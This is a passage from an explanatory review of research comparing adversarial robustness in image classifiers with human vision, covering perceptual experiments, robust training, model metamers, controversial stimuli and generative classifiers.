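Suppose a viewer's sense of how much more an image looks like a dog than a cat is a score that varies normally from one look to the next, with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer answers "dog" whenever the score is above zero. For a clear photograph of a cat, the average score might be −3, so the viewer answers "dog" 0.13% of the time. A perturbation that adds 0.1 to the score raises this to 0.19%, a change that only a very large experiment could detect. For a photograph of an omelette, the average might be zero, and the same perturbation would raise the share of "dog" answers from 50% to 54%.

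Viewers may be unaware of these effects, so asking them to name what they perceive can miss information that a forced choice reveals. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, point to patients with damage to the visual part of the brain who cannot describe a line in front of them but can correctly say whether it is horizontal or vertical. In their own experiments, listeners could not transcribe speech commands that researchers had distorted, but could still tell them from the same recordings played backwards.

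### Unlimited time and smaller budgets

Veerabadran and colleagues used forced choices to test budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, closer to those in research on classifiers. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The researchers used six networks to make perturbations meant to survive rotation, resizing and shifting, because people view screens from different distances and angles.

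The table describes three versions of the experiment, each with almost 400 participants. The last column gives the 95% range for how often people chose the picture the networks favoured, averaged over the budgets.

| First copy | Second copy | Example of the question | Chose the networks' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat made more cat-like to networks | The same cat made less cat-like | Which looks more like a cat? | 53% to 55% |
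| Another object perturbed towards "cat" | The same perturbation, mirrored left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 55% to 57% |
| Omelette perturbed towards "cat" | The same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? In other trials, a truck? | 55% to 57% |

Each version addresses a weakness in another. In the first, people could have chosen the sharper picture because a sharp cat looks more like a cat. The second uses a mirrored perturbation as a control, but the attacked copy looked more distorted than the mirrored one, although a separate check found that distortion did not explain people's choices. The third asks both questions about the same pair. Someone who always picked the sharper or less distorted copy would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, averaging 50%. The 55% to 57% agreement in that version is the best evidence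 that the perturbations carry class-specific information that people can use.

The effect was small. In the third version, at a budget of 2 levels, people chose the image that the networks scored higher 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. A bias of two points is too small to detect in one person's answers. Each participant had 96 test trials, or about 24 per budget if they were evenly divided, and the result of random guessing over 24 trials typically differs from 50% by about 10 points. Over some 9,000 trials from all the participants, the typical difference is about half a point.

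People also made relatively few mistakes when classifying a single attacked picture, even at 16 levels. The perturbations therefore biased comparisons without generally changing what people thought the object was. This qualifies the idea that people do not use the faint patterns that networks learn, since they seem slightly sensitive to at least some of them, but they normally answer based on the visible object.

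The type of network also mattered. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture, and with self-attention networks, which can combine information from distant parts of it. When participants compared the two using perturbations of 16 levels, they chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edges. People may therefore be responding partly to ordinary changes in outlines that are too faint to notice.

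### Why people might resist

One explanation is that the eye never passes much of the perturbation on to the brain. Vision is sharpest in about the central 5 degrees and gets steadily blurrier further out. The pictures in the 2018 experiment were 14.2 degrees wide, so fine changes near their edges may have had little effect. Zhou and Firestone add that the panda perturbation is often too small for a monitor to display.

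Limited acuity cannot be the whole explanation. Dujmović and colleagues point out that some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but ignore. In their later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues also found no reliably strong gain from blurring the networks' input. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, from 2026, tests the related idea that networks trained with guidance from brain data are more robust because they rely on coarser detail. It trains other networks to favour particular levels of detail and finds that this preference and the gain in robustness can occur one without the other.

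Eye movements may also protect people from these perturbations. A classifier receives one fixed grid of numbers, but a person looks at several points in turn, and each movement changes which parts of the picture are sharp. A perturbation would have to work across all these views. The 2018 experiment removed most of this protection by showing each picture too briefly for people to look around it. The later experiments allowed eye movements and still found a bias, but their perturbations were built to work across changes of view.

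The visual system also has far more feedback connections than feedforward ones, whereas the networks in the 2018 attack passed information only forward. Feedback takes time, so showing an image briefly and then a distracting pattern limits it. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback might correct the first impression when people have longer to look. They also raised the possibility that people with unlimited time are just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that cannot be found using feedforward networks.

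*Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, a 2026 study of very fast responses to pictures, casts some doubt on feedback as a full explanation. If people and networks differ early in processing, the cause cannot lie only in later stages. However, the study did not test adversarial images.

Differences in how people and networks learn could matter too. Veerabadran and colleagues note that people learn from much richer input than a collection of photographs, use vision for many tasks besides naming objects, and perceive scenes in three dimensions. They cite studies in which training on more data, training on several tasks at once, or adding feedback connections made networks more robust. This evidence doesn't show how much each difference contributes to human resistance.

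### The attack that nobody has run on a person

Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people have never faced a white-box attack. Every perturbation in these experiments was made using networks and had to transfer to people. Poor transfer can mean that the target is robust, or only that it differs from the networks used to make the attack. Nakkiran's modified PGD examples almost never fooled a newly trained network, although a direct PGD attack could easily have fooled it. The gap between 52% for people and 85.3% for a network could also have either explanation, because that network was much more like the attacked ones than a person is.

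Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated pictures on which two of four classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about 50% of the time when it was in the pair used to make the picture, and 65% to 72% of the time when it was not. Part of this gap comes from the design, because two classifiers that always disagree must average 50%. Still, a classifier's agreement with people on pictures aimed at other classifiers gave little indication of how badly it would do when targeted itself. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's earlier suggestion that individual people may have their own weaknesses, which stay hidden because nobody can easily target them.

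An attacker could in principle search without gradients, using a person's answers as Square Attack uses a network's exact scores. But such a search can take thousands of tries per picture, and no participant in the 2018 experiment completed more than 950 trials in total. Each answer was also only a button press that might have been different on another try, so the search would need many answers to measure the effect of a single small change.

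A more practical approach is to attack a model of the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a study by Yuan and colleagues (2020), who trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter pictures. The changes influenced both monkeys and people in the predicted direction, but were not subtle. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applies much smaller perturbations to networks that model human brain scans. These perturbations were below the level that people could detect in a pilot test. According to the paper, the effect of such noise on the brain's own responses is unknown.

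## Whether robust training brings classifiers closer to human vision

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can change what people report seeing, while those made with ordinary networks influence people's answers only slightly. This suggests that robust networks and people use some of the same visual evidence. But in a more direct comparison, even the most robust classifiers gave different labels from people on pictures that people labeled consistently.

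### Gradients that follow outlines

An input gradient has an entry for each pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. For an ordinary network, the image looks like random noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other features that matter to people. To display the gradients, they only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest.

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose one pixel favours the true class by 0.4 on average and another by 0.02. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, raising either pixel's weight by 0.01 lets the attacker lower the score by an extra 0.001. For the first pixel, the same increase raises the average score by 0.004, which more than makes up for this. For the second, it raises the score by only 0.0002, so robust training leaves that weight at zero. The remaining weights belong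 to pixels where the classes differ strongly, such as the strokes of a digit. The input gradient of a linear classifier is a multiple of its weights, so it is also concentrated on those pixels. Tsipras and colleagues saw this pattern in a linear classifier that separated 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while robust training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

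The researchers also ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training, such as 32 levels for CIFAR-10 networks trained at 4. The results looked like noisy copies of the original photographs for ordinary networks, but often looked like pictures of another class for robust ones. The researchers relied on their own impressions rather than a test with participants, and they called their work on gradients "only exploratory".

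Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that adversarial training shares this effect with randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10 the gradients matched perception best at an intermediate level of robustness and less well as robustness increased further.

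### Perturbations that change what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the effect on 119 people. They ran PGD on an ordinary 50-layer network and on three versions trained against ℓ2 attacks with budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no distracting pattern afterwards, and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

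The researchers focused on ℓ2 budgets of up to 30, a range in which random noise does not stop people recognising objects. On these 224 by 224 pictures, a budget of 30 allows a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel value. This budget is about five times the ℓ2 length of the largest perturbation within the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, but well below the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs.

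Untargeted attacks at a budget of 30, generated with the network trained at a budget of 3, led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. In targeted attacks, people chose the attacker's category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect in the untargeted test and none in the targeted one. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, within the same budget, did not work either.

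The untargeted effect was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it does not seem to depend on very brief viewing. People still needed a perturbation about twice as large to make errors at the same rate as a second robust network. Robust training at a budget of 1 produced much weaker effects on people than training at 3, and training against max-norm attacks produced weaker targeted effects than training against ℓ2 attacks.

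People can see these perturbations. A picture of a dog that gains enough of a bird's features has arguably become a picture of a bird, so people are not necessarily wrong to change their answer. The experiment is strong evidence that robust networks and people share some of the cues for "bird", but it does not show that people are vulnerable to changes they cannot see.

### When a successful attack also misleads people

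These shared cues make robust accuracy harder to interpret. Bartoldson and colleagues studied the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which AutoAttack fooled their record-setting network. Every change was within the standard limit of 8/255. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked pictures, and the three people then classified the originals.

On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every attacked picture that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, compared with the network's 73.71%. The human figure is close to the limit of about 90% that the team's scaling laws had predicted for networks.

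The researchers called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures, about 7% of the full test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a deer where the original showed a bird. Most of the others no longer showed a clear object.

A classifier that matched human judgement would therefore score below 100% on this benchmark, because the benchmark keeps the original label even when the attack has made a picture look like something else. Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Attacks used in training can cause the same problem. In one example, a 10-step PGD attack made a horse look partly like a dog, and training on that picture would have taught the network to label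 it a horse.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate from three people who knew the project. It is also an upper limit on how well people would do under attack, since the perturbations targeted the network, not people. The close match with the scaling laws could be partly a coincidence, but the altered pictures are good evidence that the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation budget sometimes lets an attacker change what people see.

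### Different pictures that are the same to a network

Robustness tests check whether a network gives the same label to pictures that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested the reverse, whether people give the same label to pictures that produce nearly the same values in a network. They started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the values in one of the network's layers nearly matched those for a photograph, and called the result a model metamer. Later layers receive nearly the same values for both pictures, so the network gives both the same label. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier rebuilt training pictures in much the same way.

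About 20 people in each experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten ordinary networks in the first experiments, metamers matched at late layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. People recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks significantly more often, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not help. But people recognised late-layer metamers from every network less often than photographs.

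Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, robustness and the recognisability of metamers had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Two other designs were about equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues concluded that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

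Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. This suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks detect. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this idea, since late-layer metamers made for one network were unrecognisable, but metamers matched to several networks at once could look natural.

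The results also depend on how researchers search for pictures that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search without gradients that finds pictures further from the original photograph than metamers are. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than they recognised metamers. Poor recognition of metamers therefore shows that a network treats some strange pictures as equivalent to a photograph, but not that most such pictures are strange.

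### Pictures on which two classifiers disagree

A more direct comparison uses controversial stimuli, pictures made so that two classifiers confidently give different answers. At least one classifier must disagree with people. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) introduced the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pictures made with two ordinary networks usually looked meaningless to people. When an ordinary network was paired with a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one, according to Reznik and colleagues.

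Reznik and colleagues applied the method to four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with a max-norm budget of 4/255. They wanted pictures with recognisable forms, so they did not adjust pixels directly. Instead, they searched among the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs:

1. Choose two classifiers and a different target label for each, such as "lion" for one and "garbage truck" for the other.
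2. Give BigGAN 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two labels, and have it generate a picture.
3. Score the picture by adding the logarithms of the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their own target labels.
4. Use an evolutionary algorithm to produce 22 new inputs at a time, guided by the scores of earlier ones, for up to 500 rounds.
5. Repeat the search at least eight times and keep the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

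The strength of the disagreement is the lower of the probabilities that the two classifiers give their target labels. If one classifier gives "lion" 90% and the other gives "garbage truck" 70%, the strength is 0.7. There were six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of labels and three pictures for each combination, for a total of 1,008 pictures.

Sixty people each judged 168 of these pictures with no time limit, and each picture received ten judgements. They chose between the two target labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The last column shows how often each classifier matched a person's choice on the pictures made to target that classifier.

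| Classifier | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

None of these results differs detectably from the 50% expected by chance. By contrast, when ten people saw the same picture, the majority choice of nine predicted the tenth person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

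Ambiguous pictures do not explain the result. On pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the classifiers agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%. On a score that also accounted for confidence, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L matched people weakly, and far less than people matched each other.

### Whether the design forces a poor score

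A classifier that shares people's preferences can score well even when the pictures are chosen for disagreement. Reznik and colleagues tested this by simulating participants whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with enough randomness to make them as inconsistent as real people. That classifier agreed with the simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the pictures made to target it.

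The simulation does not remove every effect of the design. Because the paired classifiers always choose opposite labels, the four scores in the table must still average 50%. In the simulation, the other three classifiers must have averaged below 40%. The real result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others on these pictures. It also shows that all four make confident mistakes, but not how common those mistakes are.

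Classifiers that were not used to make the pictures provide better evidence about the general gap between models and people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench on all 1,008 pictures. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 points (uncertainty range 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 models reached 73.2%. Two models agreed with each other no more often than a model and a person did, so the models do not simply share one non-human way of classifying these pictures.

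This gap may still be larger than it would be on randomly generated pictures, because the search selected pictures that were difficult for robust classifiers, not pictures that were difficult for people. Several of the 17 also have designs similar to those of the original four.

Reznik and colleagues also detected no link between a model's robust accuracy and its agreement with people. Agreement's correlations with robust accuracy, accuracy on clean pictures and model size ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With only 17 models, a correlation would need to be almost 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a modest link. The finding is consistent with the weak correlation Feather and colleagues found among adversarially trained networks.

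### Near photographs and far from them

Robust training can make networks more like people but still leave large disagreements, because it directly controls the network's answers only near the training pictures. A perturbation that changes every value in a 224 by 224 picture by the full 4 levels has an ℓ2 length of about 6, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Most of the space between photographs is therefore outside the regions that training covers. Adversarial training does not specify where the boundary between "lion" and "garbage truck" should be in that space, but BigGAN can generate pictures there that people classify consistently.

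This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations at a budget of 30 were ten times as large as those used to train their most effective network, yet they still affected people in the intended way. Even when targeted attacks started from pure noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time. Some similarity to human vision evidently extends well beyond the training budget.

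The two experiments also test different things. A perturbation can make people see a bird if it contains enough of the bird cues that the network and people share, even though the network may also respond to many other cues that people ignore. A search for disagreement between two networks favours those other cues, since shared ones would push both networks towards the same answer. The metamer results also suggest that each network has its own specific cues. Salvatore and colleagues likewise found that the sets of pictures that robust networks confidently assign to a class had far more dimensions than the photographs of that class.

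The type of robust training may account for some of the difference. Gaziv and colleagues got their strongest results with ℓ2 training, whereas all the classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested came from work on max-norm robustness at 4/255. The Reznik study shows that the most robust classifiers still agree with people much less than two people agree with each other. It included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether robust training improved agreement with people on these pictures.

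### Generative classifiers

Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers, which model what pictures of each class look like instead of learning only how to separate the classes. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the best label is the one that makes the picture most probable. Such a model has to learn something about the whole picture, including parts that a standard classifier could ignore.

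Golan and colleagues found early support for the idea. Among nine MNIST models, Schott and colleagues' model, which has a separate generative network for each digit, predicted people's judgements best. On CIFAR-10, the best of seven models was a hybrid trained both to classify pictures and to model how probable they are. But the hybrid had no clear advantage over adversarially trained networks on the controversial pictures alone, and no model predicted people's judgements as well as other people did.

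*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) turned large text-to-image models into classifiers. For two of the three models, the method adds noise to a picture and uses the model to remove it, once for each label, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". It then picks the label whose reconstructions are closest to the original picture.

Some test pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog covered in clock faces. When the three generative models chose either the shape label or the texture label for these pictures, they chose the shape 92% to 99% of the time, compared with an average of 96% for people and 21% for a standard ResNet-50. One of the three, Google's Imagen, also had the most human-like pattern of mistakes among all the models tested on 17 sets of unusual pictures, though people's mistakes were still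 much more similar to each other's than to Imagen's.

Some of the preference for shape may come from the noise rather than generative modelling. Training a ResNet-50 on pictures with similar noise raised its preference for shape from 21% to 57%, and adding noise during testing too raised it to 78%. A preference for shape does not guarantee human-like vision in other respects. Feather and colleagues found that training ordinary networks to rely less on texture did not make their metamers easier to recognise.

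None of the 17 sets contained pictures made to fool the generative models. Reznik and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether such classifiers place the boundaries between ImageNet categories where people do. One obstacle is computation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that these classifiers must repeat the denoising for every label, which makes a full evaluation on ImageNet's 1,000 categories impractical. Searching for controversial pictures would take even more computation, because a single run can require classifying up to 11,000 pictures. Comparing only the two target labels would take much less, but it would not show whether one of the other 998 scored higher.
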